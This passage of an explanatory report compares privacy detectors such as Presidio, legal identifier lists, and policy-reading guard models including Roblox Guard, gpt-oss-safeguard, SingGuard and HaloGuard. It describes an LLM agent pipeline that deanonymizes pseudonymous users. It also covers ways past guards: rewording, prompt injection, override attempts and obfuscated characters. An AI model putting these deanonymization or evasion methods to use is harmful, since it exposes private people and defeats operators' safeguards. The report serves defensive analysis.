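The spaCy model in Microsoft's examples has 18 labels, including works of art and ordinal numbers, but none that means "private". Presidio translates some of these labels into its own types. For instance, NORP, spaCy's label for nationalities and religious or political groups, becomes NRP.

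In Microsoft's example sentence, "Bill Clinton used to be the president of the United States", Presidio detects a person and a location. That is the right output for a program that indexes news, but a chatbot that masked both could not answer a simple history question.

### National numbers and health records

Governments created national identification numbers to keep registers of taxpayers, patients and companies. Microsoft's documentation lists formats for these numbers from 11 countries, including Poland, India and South Korea. The list omits Brazil and Japan, so a developer with users there has to write a recognizer or look for a newer version that includes one.

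Several of these formats, such as the Australian Business Number, identify companies. Anyone can look up an Australian Business Number in a public register, but a safeguard that enables every entity type will still hide it.

Microsoft doesn't present Presidio's list as an implementation of any law, but it overlaps heavily with the best-known legal list of identifiers. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, lets hospitals and insurers share patient records without permission once they have removed what identifies the patient. Under the law's Safe Harbor method, they must remove 18 kinds of identifier:

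- names
- places smaller than a state, with an exception for the first three digits of most postcodes
- dates connected with the person, except the year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and license or certificate numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
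- any other unique number, characteristic or code

Presidio's types are broader than Safe Harbor's list in some places and narrower in others. Its type for people covers both doctors and patients, although Safe Harbor doesn't require hospitals to remove doctors' names, according to the Network for Public Health Law (2020). Its type for Social Security numbers matches only all nine digits, while Safe Harbor forbids keeping even the last four.

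The last item on the legal list is the hardest to turn into software. The US health department's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) gives the example of a patient whose record lists the occupation "current President of State University", which no fixed pattern would find. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from the remaining information. This condition concerns what people know, so it has no equivalent in a list of entity types.

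The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data in *CHAPTER I General provisions* as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", rather than by a closed list. A person can be identified directly or indirectly, and names and identification numbers are only examples of identifiers. Recital 26, quoted in Korff (2025), counts "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, including singling the person out. IAPP's *Recital 26, the Digital Omnibus and why deidentification statements are becoming inevitable* explains that what is reasonably likely depends on cost, time and technology.

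| Source | Purpose | What it selects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News labels | Extracting facts from text | Names of people, places and organizations, private or not |
| National number formats | Keeping registers | Numbers with a fixed form |
| HIPAA Safe Harbor | Sharing patient records | 18 kinds of identifier, with conditions |
| GDPR | Deciding when data protection law applies | Any information about an identifiable person |

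### The same fact in other words

A detector matches written forms, such as 16 digits or a capitalized name. People often use language models to reword or translate text, which can put the same fact in a form the detector doesn't match.

This can happen without an attacker. A model summarizing a personnel file might write "the head of the Leeds office" in place of a name. Every colleague would know who that is, but the detector would flag "Leeds" at most.

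Text can also look like personal data without disclosing any. A help page may show a sample card number, and a form may contain a made-up name. *REDACT* (2026) presents a benchmark of 51 types of personal data in 25 languages. It reports that no existing public benchmark recorded whether a mention disclosed something real or was hypothetical, already redacted or only partly exposed. A detector could therefore score well on those benchmarks by flagging every sample number, even though its users would get false alarms.

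### Identification without a name

In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency gave researchers hospital records of state employees with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for $20. Both files contained postcodes, birth dates and sex, and Sweeney matched them to find the medical record of the state's governor, William Weld. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney estimated that these three details together were probably unique for 87% of the US population.

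A rough calculation shows why. If birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. In a postcode area with n people, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is

(1 − 1/58,400)^(n − 1)

This is about 86% for an area of 8,500 people and 65% for one of 25,000. Each detail by itself fits thousands of people.

Later estimates were lower, and HHS's guidance puts the figure at over 50%. With only the year of birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code, as Safe Harbor allows, the figure falls to about 0.04%. The people who wrote the rule clearly expected this kind of matching and dealt with it by making the details less precise.

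A detector that uses only the entity types can lose that protection. Presidio's list includes dates but doesn't distinguish birth dates from appointment dates. Microsoft suggests removing unnecessary recognizers to reduce false positives, and an operator who doesn't want meeting dates masked may well remove the date recognizer. Presidio's built-in list doesn't include postcodes or sex.

### Language models as investigators

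Sweeney needed two tables with matching columns. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched people from ordinary writing. Given two collections of pseudonymous profiles, their system works in three steps:

1. A language model reads each person's text and extracts details that bear on identity, such as a profession or hobby.
2. The system turns these details into vectors and searches the other collection for the closest ones, much as Stable Diffusion's filter compares pictures with phrases.
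3. A language model examines the best candidates and decides whether any of them is the same person.

The researchers tested the system on accounts whose true matches they already knew. One test linked accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, using people who had mentioned one profile in the other. Another matched users across Reddit communities that discuss movies, and a third matched the earlier half of a user's Reddit history to the later half. In the best case, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that level of precision.

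Lermen and colleagues also gave an AI agent full internet access and had it identify Hacker News users and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a project in which Anthropic's AI interviewed professionals about their work. The agent identified them with high precision, and the researchers say the same task would take a dedicated human investigator hours.

Tianshi Li had already tried something similar on the scientists' interviews, which Anthropic released in December 2025. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li linked 6 of 24 interviews to specific scientific works using widely available models with web search. Some of those works had several authors, so a link didn't always identify a single person.

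These results probably overstate the risk for an average person. People who link their accounts may reveal more in what they write, and the two halves of one Reddit history share the same habits and interests. The system can only match people who have a second profile, and one message to a chatbot contains much less information than years of comments. Even at 90% precision, one in ten proposed matches is wrong, which could seriously harm someone who is blamed for a stranger's posts.

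Still, a detector that removes names and numbers can do little to prevent this kind of matching. In an interview with a scientist, what identifies the scientist is the research itself, and deleting that would leave little worth publishing. The experiments also affect how much text the GDPR covers. If identifying someone takes a few minutes of computing instead of hours of human work, more text concerns an "identifiable" person, even though the detector's list hasn't changed.

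### What recent tests found

These detectors work best on numbers with a fixed format. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested Presidio and three commercial services on scanned documents from a collection used to train document classifiers. The table shows how many documents with a Social Security number each tool found.

| Detector | Found | Missed per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio | 97% | 30 |
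| Google DLP | 93% | 70 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 77% | 230 |
| Microsoft's Azure language service | 70% | 300 |

Presidio, a free library, beat all three commercial services here, including Microsoft's, although Microsoft's documentation says commercial services often have better coverage or accuracy. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Presidio found every Social Security number and IP address in two test sets. The scans are presumably harder because software must first convert the image to text.

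The detectors' coverage was much worse than their accuracy. Of the 11 sensitive types the researchers recorded in the scans, seven were supported by none of the four detectors, and only two, Social Security numbers and ages, were supported by all four. No detector could distinguish a home address from an employer's address, which companies print on every letter. The researchers ended up marking the documents by hand.

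*SurrogateShield* (2026), which presents a rival tool, gives another count. In 1,124 queries, that tool found 553 details of types that the researchers considered outside Presidio's scope, including 206 organizations, 197 addresses, 77 postcodes and 32 keys for online services. The comparison is a little unfair, since an operator can make Presidio detect organizations with a line of configuration. The paper also reports that none of the known personal details in the queries reached the language model unmasked. But a tool can be scored only on details that somebody labeled, so a detail of a type missing from the labels can't count as a leak.

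Names and addresses are harder to detect than numbers. In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free detector that developers can run themselves and adapt. It has 1.5 billion parameters and covers eight categories of private data. Each token can get one of 33 labels. One label means "not private", and each category has four labels, which mark the beginning, inside or end of a detail, or a detail one token long. A final step picks the most plausible sequence of labels, so that a detail can't end before it begins. OpenAI describes the detection as "context-aware", meaning that it uses the surrounding text as well as the form of the detail.

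*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an outside evaluation, tested the model on 32 benchmarks. Emails were the easiest to find, followed by phone numbers, account numbers, addresses and people. The model scored 0.855 on one set of synthetic texts and 0.559 on another, so a single published score is a poor guide to how well it will do on a company's own data. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o did best on medical texts (0.702) and legal texts (0.587).

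Newer models aren't better at detecting every type of personal data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* cites work in which large language models did worse than simple patterns on Social Security numbers. In *Mind the Gap*, a Qwen language model had the highest overall score but was too weak on some types to use alone. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a small model that handles both safety labels and personal data did best on structured details such as emails and phone numbers, while a classifier trained for the task was better with names and usernames. Developers can use patterns for numbers and a model for names, as Presidio already does.

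Personal-data detectors, like moderation labels, are hard to compare because their categories differ. Privacy Filter deliberately leaves out organizations and general locations, so *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* compares it with another model only on the categories Privacy Filter covers. That is fair to Privacy Filter, but a company that needs to hide the names of client organizations still has to know that the model leaves them out.

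The scoring can also be generous. *Mind the Gap* counts a detection as correct if it overlaps the true detail and has the right type. A detector that finds only "Smith" in "Anna Smith" gets full credit, but masking what it found leaves "Anna" in the text. The paper acknowledges that its scores are therefore an upper limit on how well the detectors would redact.

Language matters mostly for detecting names, because email addresses look much the same everywhere. The multilingual comparison ran Presidio with a large language-specific spaCy model for 14 languages and one small multilingual model for the rest. Context words also need translating, because a postcode recognizer that looks for "zip" won't recognize the German word *Postleitzahl* as context.

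The clearest evidence that error rates vary with the origin of a name comes from *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022), which tested three ready-made masking systems on sample customer-service messages with names inserted. Error rates differed significantly between groups and were highest for names associated with Black, Asian and Pacific Islander people. Those systems predate the current detectors, so the size of the gap may have changed. An average error rate over all names would not show this gap.

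These tests all use prepared collections of text, so they don't measure how often deployed chatbots leak personal data. An outsider would find it hard to trace such a leak to a detector, because a reply that contains a stranger's phone number looks the same whether the detector missed the number, the operator had turned off phone number detection, or there was no detector.

### Accidental exposure and deliberate extraction

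Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that the tools were made to reduce accidental exposure. Microsoft's *Presidio* page warns that "there is no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information" and tells users to add other systems and protections. Thoughtworks (2025), a consulting firm whose teams have used Presidio with language models in companies with strict data-sharing rules, also advises caution in relying on its results.

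This kind of detector is a good defense against accidental leaks. Suppose employees paste 1,000 documents with Social Security numbers into a chatbot. A detector as accurate as Presidio was on the scans would catch about 970 of them, and nobody would be trying to get the other 30 past it. It would also mask a few harmless names, which is a minor drawback.

The defense is weaker when an assistant can read many people's records and the user wants someone else's. The user can ask again in different words or ask for facts that have no entity type, and needs only one useful detail to get through.

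The developer can avoid depending on the detector by limiting what the assistant can read. A bank's chatbot that can open only the logged-in customer's account can't disclose another customer's balance, however it words its reply. The detector can then do the job it was made for, such as masking a card number the customer types into the chat by mistake.

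## Guard models that read a policy written for the deployment

A bank can restrict which accounts its chatbot opens, but it can't restrict what customers type, so it still needs to define which messages to block. It can write its own rules and use a guard model that reads them along with each message, instead of choosing from someone else's labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating in the game. Neither Llama Guard nor OpenAI's moderation service has a category for such posts.

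A developer can also write the rules and use them to generate training examples for an ordinary classifier. The classifier learns the rules during training and doesn't read them afterwards.

### How Roblox trained its guard model

The gaming platform Roblox has 25 categories of forbidden content. Some, such as hate speech, are on almost every company's list. Others suit Roblox in particular, such as directing users off the platform. Nandwana and colleagues, who work at Roblox, built a guard model called Roblox Guard 1.0 in six steps:

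1. They gave a language model the text of Roblox's policy and had it invent situations in which a chatbot might break the rules.
2. Three other models wrote the chatbot's replies.
3. Further models judged whether each reply broke the policy.
4. The researchers added three public safety datasets. They kept each dataset's own categories and definitions, so the guard had to learn to apply whichever list came with an example.
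5. For about two-thirds of the examples, another model supplied a written explanation of the label. The researchers also varied the order of the label, category and explanation, so that the guard wouldn't depend on one format.
6. They trained Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on the resulting 384,233 examples.

The guard receives the operator's categories, the user's prompt and, when it checks a reply, the chatbot's answer. It returns a verdict on whether the text breaks the rules. A typical check with 770 tokens of input took about 0.87 seconds on a rented cloud server. A longer policy adds to that time because the policy is part of the input for every message.

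### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar rules

For their main test, Nandwana and colleagues had staff try to provoke a chatbot into breaking Roblox's rules, and policy experts labeled the 2,872 results. Roblox Guard had an F1 score of 79.6%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, 55.5% for Google's ShieldGemma and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3.

Roblox Guard had already been trained on these rules, since 45% of its training examples came from the same policy. When the researchers trained a version without those examples, its score fell to 20.3%. That version was trained on the category lists of three public datasets, so Roblox's list was new to it, much as a new customer's policy would be. The smaller training set may explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it, because the score on prompts from Aegis, one of the three public datasets, fell only from 91.9% to 89.4%.

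The test also barely covers the rules specific to Roblox. Seven of the 25 categories have five examples or fewer (paid random items has two), and three categories have none.

Six of the other benchmarks came from datasets that Roblox Guard hadn't trained on. Out of seven models, it came first on two of these benchmarks, tied for first on another and came third on a fourth. It came sixth on XSTest, which checks whether models are too cautious about harmless prompts, and last on a dataset from OpenAI's 2022 moderation research. These benchmarks mostly cover familiar harms, so they test how models handle new wording more than how they handle new rules.

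### gpt-oss-safeguard and SingGuard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a free model in two sizes. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so a developer can see how it interpreted a rule and reword the rule if necessary. The method came from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to classify a text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. The model OpenAI adapted to make the larger version scored 32.5%, so training it to apply policies added about 14 percentage points.

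OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard may be too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computation. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company runs small classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they flag. This saves a lot of computation but brings back a fixed definition. If the small classifier misses a message, nothing compares that message with the written policy.

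Ant Group's SingGuard also reads a policy, and it handles images as well as text. To train it for policy changes, its developers took an example, edited a rule by adding an exemption or widening its scope, and relabeled the example under the edited rule. The same picture could therefore be labeled unsafe in one training example and safe in another.

They tested this on 2,000 examples, split equally among four situations. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for SingGuard in its slowest mode and for the best rival tested, a general-purpose Qwen model.

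| Effect of the operator's rules | Qwen3-32B-Thinking | SingGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe content stays unsafe | 64.8% | 75.8% |
| Safe content stays safe | 93.2% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe content becomes safe | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Safe content becomes unsafe | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Average | 70.9% | 74.2% |

The fourth row is relevant to operators who add a rule. Adding the missing category to the policy took one sentence, but SingGuard still missed 43% of the content that only the new rule prohibited.

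*SingGuard* reports an average of 7.28 seconds per item when the model reasons through every rule, and 0.43 seconds when it answers directly. A mixed mode that reasons only about uncertain cases took 0.67 seconds and was almost as accurate as full reasoning. The developers found that the model judged more reliably when it considered each rule separately. They built a way to do this for many rules in a single pass, which made a smaller version of SingGuard more than five times faster when checking 30 rules.

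Image guards may also do worse with unfamiliar definitions. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), one existing model scored 62.5 on the benchmark's ordinary policies and 39.5 on a set that the benchmark's makers had kept out of their own training data. The second set may simply be harder.

### Policies with exceptions

Real policies have exceptions and conditions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy. In the simplest version, a model could judge each rule separately. The next version added rules that depended on others. In one example, a chatbot normally has to say that its guidance on privacy isn't legal advice. An exception waives this for a user under deadline pressure, but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. The hardest version expressed the same structure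 in invented terms, so models couldn't rely on what they already knew about safety.

The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases with the simplest policies, 35.3% with policies that had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with policies that used invented terms.

This scoring is strict. Across the three versions, the policies average about 21 rules. If a model judges each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole set right in

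0.97^20 ≈ 54%

of cases. A score of 12.9% would correspond to about 90% per rule. A filter that only has to decide whether to block a message needs to know whether any rule was broken, so it could do better than these figures suggest. An operator who wants to warn people for breaking one rule and ban them for breaking another needs the exact set.

### Training on a written constitution

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two small classifiers from the company Astroware. They use an approach that Anthropic introduced as "constitutional classifiers". The developers describe forbidden and permitted content in a set of documents called a constitution, and a language model generates training examples from it.

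Astroware's constitution has 29 documents about harmful content and 17 about ordinary harmless subjects, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. The document on violence, for example, has a category for arson, which has a subcategory for the use of accelerants. The finished classifier returns whether a prompt is safe and which broad policy applies, but not the subcategory.

The developers argue that such a classifier can cover more when its categories are divided into detailed subcategories. If they ask a language model for examples of "violence", it tends to produce the same few obvious kinds, and the classifier never trains on the others. Asking for examples of each subcategory separately produces more variety. Narrow subcategories also make it easier to write a harmless counterpart for each one.

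This is plausible, but *HaloGuard 1.0* includes no experiment that tests it. A fair test would train a second classifier on the same number of examples, generated from the 46 documents without the subcategories, and compare the two. Dividing a category such as arson into subcategories also doesn't help with a kind of harm that nobody thought to include.

### Harmless near-neighbors

A fire investigator's report and a request for help with arson may both contain the words "accelerant" and "pour pattern". If these words appear only in harmful training examples, the classifier can learn to flag the words themselves. The HaloGuard developers therefore generated harmless prompts for each harmful subcategory, using the same subject and vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, history or law enforcement.

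About 48% of the 1.26 million examples are harmless prompts close to a forbidden subject, 17% are everyday harmless prompts, and 35% are harmful. The developers kept each harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart together in either the training or the test data, so that the classifier couldn't recognize the subject of a test prompt from a counterpart it had seen in training.

The method is meant to prevent false alarms like those of the retrained web-agent detector. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its average F1 score was 90.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best rival. That is impressive for its size, although its training data included material from the training portions of four of those benchmarks. No version without the near-neighbors exists for comparison, so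 their contribution is unknown.

The results were much worse in some languages. The smaller model wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The constitution was the same for every language, so its definitions can't explain the difference.

The developers partly blame a shortage of harmful examples in those languages, but their own figures don't fit that explanation well. Harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the Indic examples and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian ones. European languages had a smaller share, 26.7%, yet their false-positive rate was only 16.2%.

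### The edges of a custom policy

A policy written for one deployment still leaves out some kinds of content, sometimes on purpose. HaloGuard is meant to detect harmful requests, so it classifies a message that only insults the chatbot as safe. This suits its purpose, but a newspaper that used it to moderate reader comments would miss much of the toxic language that Perspective was built to detect.

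Rules can also be unclear. One of SingGuard's examples pairs a rule titled "Wildlife in Aquatic or Semi-Aquatic Environments" with a photo of a rhinoceros near water. The model treated the rule as describing the scene but not forbidding it, and passed the photo. That seems right, but another model could reasonably have blocked it, because whoever wrote the rule named a subject without saying what was wrong with it.

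Many operators will probably not write a policy. SingGuard's default policy has one line for each of seven harmful categories. One of them, "Politically Sensitive Content", includes political advocacy. A chatbot that helps people compare election candidates could block much of its own subject matter if its operator kept this default. Roblox's rule against directing users off the platform would be just as unsuitable for a travel site that links to airlines.

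Shared templates could make copied policies more common. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the nonprofit ROOST plans to offer policy templates so that smaller platforms don't have to start from scratch. An operator that adopts a template without editing it is using borrowed category definitions. Good figures on how often this happens are hard to find.

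Even so, a copied policy is easier to fix than a copied label. An operator can read the line about political advocacy and delete it, which nobody could do with the hidden phrases in Stable Diffusion's filter. Changing a trained classifier's definition normally requires new training.

A custom policy doesn't change the guard model's tokenizer. Roblox Guard uses the tokenizer from Llama 3.1 and HaloGuard uses the one from Qwen3.5, so either could split a message differently from the main model. HaloGuard's developers added altered copies of both harmful and harmless prompts to its training data, using unusual spacing, look-alike characters and various encodings, so that the alteration alone wouldn't decide the verdict.

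### Attackers who adapt

Reading a policy also exposes the guard to prompt injection, because it receives both its rules and the content it judges as text. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a guard that receives its policy as a trusted instruction and the content in a marked, untrusted area. This should help, but the model still has to treat the marked text as content to judge, not as instructions.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with user messages that tried to override its instructions. The smaller version resisted in 51.2% of cases, compared with 63.9% for the model it is based on. OpenAI tested the model as a chatbot, a use the company advises against, so the results are only weak evidence of how it would behave as a guard.

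None of the scores for Roblox Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, SingGuard or HaloGuard comes from a test in which attackers changed their messages in response to the guard's verdicts. SingGuard's attack tests use a fixed collection of attacks. Astroware describes a weekly contest in which successful attacks become training examples for the next version, but its July report gives no results. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) comes closest to such a test, with ten rounds in which new test cases drew on feedback from the guard.

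The published scores therefore measure only average coverage, while a security boundary depends on the worst case.

### Comparing purpose-written and borrowed categories

A direct comparison would test the same model with an off-the-shelf policy and with one written for the product, and score both against what the operator wanted to block. None of these studies made this comparison, but some separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the model.

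In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) had two language models compare the labels in ten public benchmark sets with the researchers' own 14-category policy. Both models agreed that the original label conflicted with the policy for 16.0% of requests and 16.2% of responses. A classifier that reproduced the benchmarks' labels perfectly would therefore be wrong about nearly one item in six under this policy. That is a rough estimate of how much error a borrowed definition can cause, and probably a high one, since some of the conflicts must be ordinary labeling mistakes.

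The HaloGuard developers found a similar disagreement when they reviewed 1,420 of their classifier's apparent errors. They decided that the benchmark was wrong in 731 of them, including one where it labeled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. But they used their own constitution as the standard, so the review can't show which definition is better.

Ovalle and colleagues also compared models under the same 14-category policy. Their classifier, which learned the policy from training examples, had an F1 score of 88.8% on requests and 89.0% on responses. Specialized guards that read the policy with each item, including gpt-oss-safeguard, scored more than 10 points lower on both and used at least twice as much computation. Since the policy was the same, the gap must come from the models, their training or the benchmark, which the researchers made themselves.

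DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a strong general-purpose model, did almost as well on requests by reading the policy. It scored 88.5% but needed at least five times as much computation. It was much weaker when Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag no more than 5% of harmless requests, catching 46.6% of the harmful ones compared with 78.6% for the trained classifier. The scores it gave requests were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so there was little room to make it slightly stricter or more lenient.

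Categories written for a deployment can therefore include what a borrowed list leaves out, and an operator can correct them without retraining a model. The evidence that a guard will then catch the added content is much weaker, as Roblox's 20.3% and SingGuard's 43% of missed violations suggest. In these studies, the larger gains came from training on examples of the policy.

An operator could combine the two approaches by starting with a policy-reading model, having people check its verdicts on real traffic, and using the corrected examples to train a faster classifier. The written policy would still be useful for labeling new examples when the rules change.
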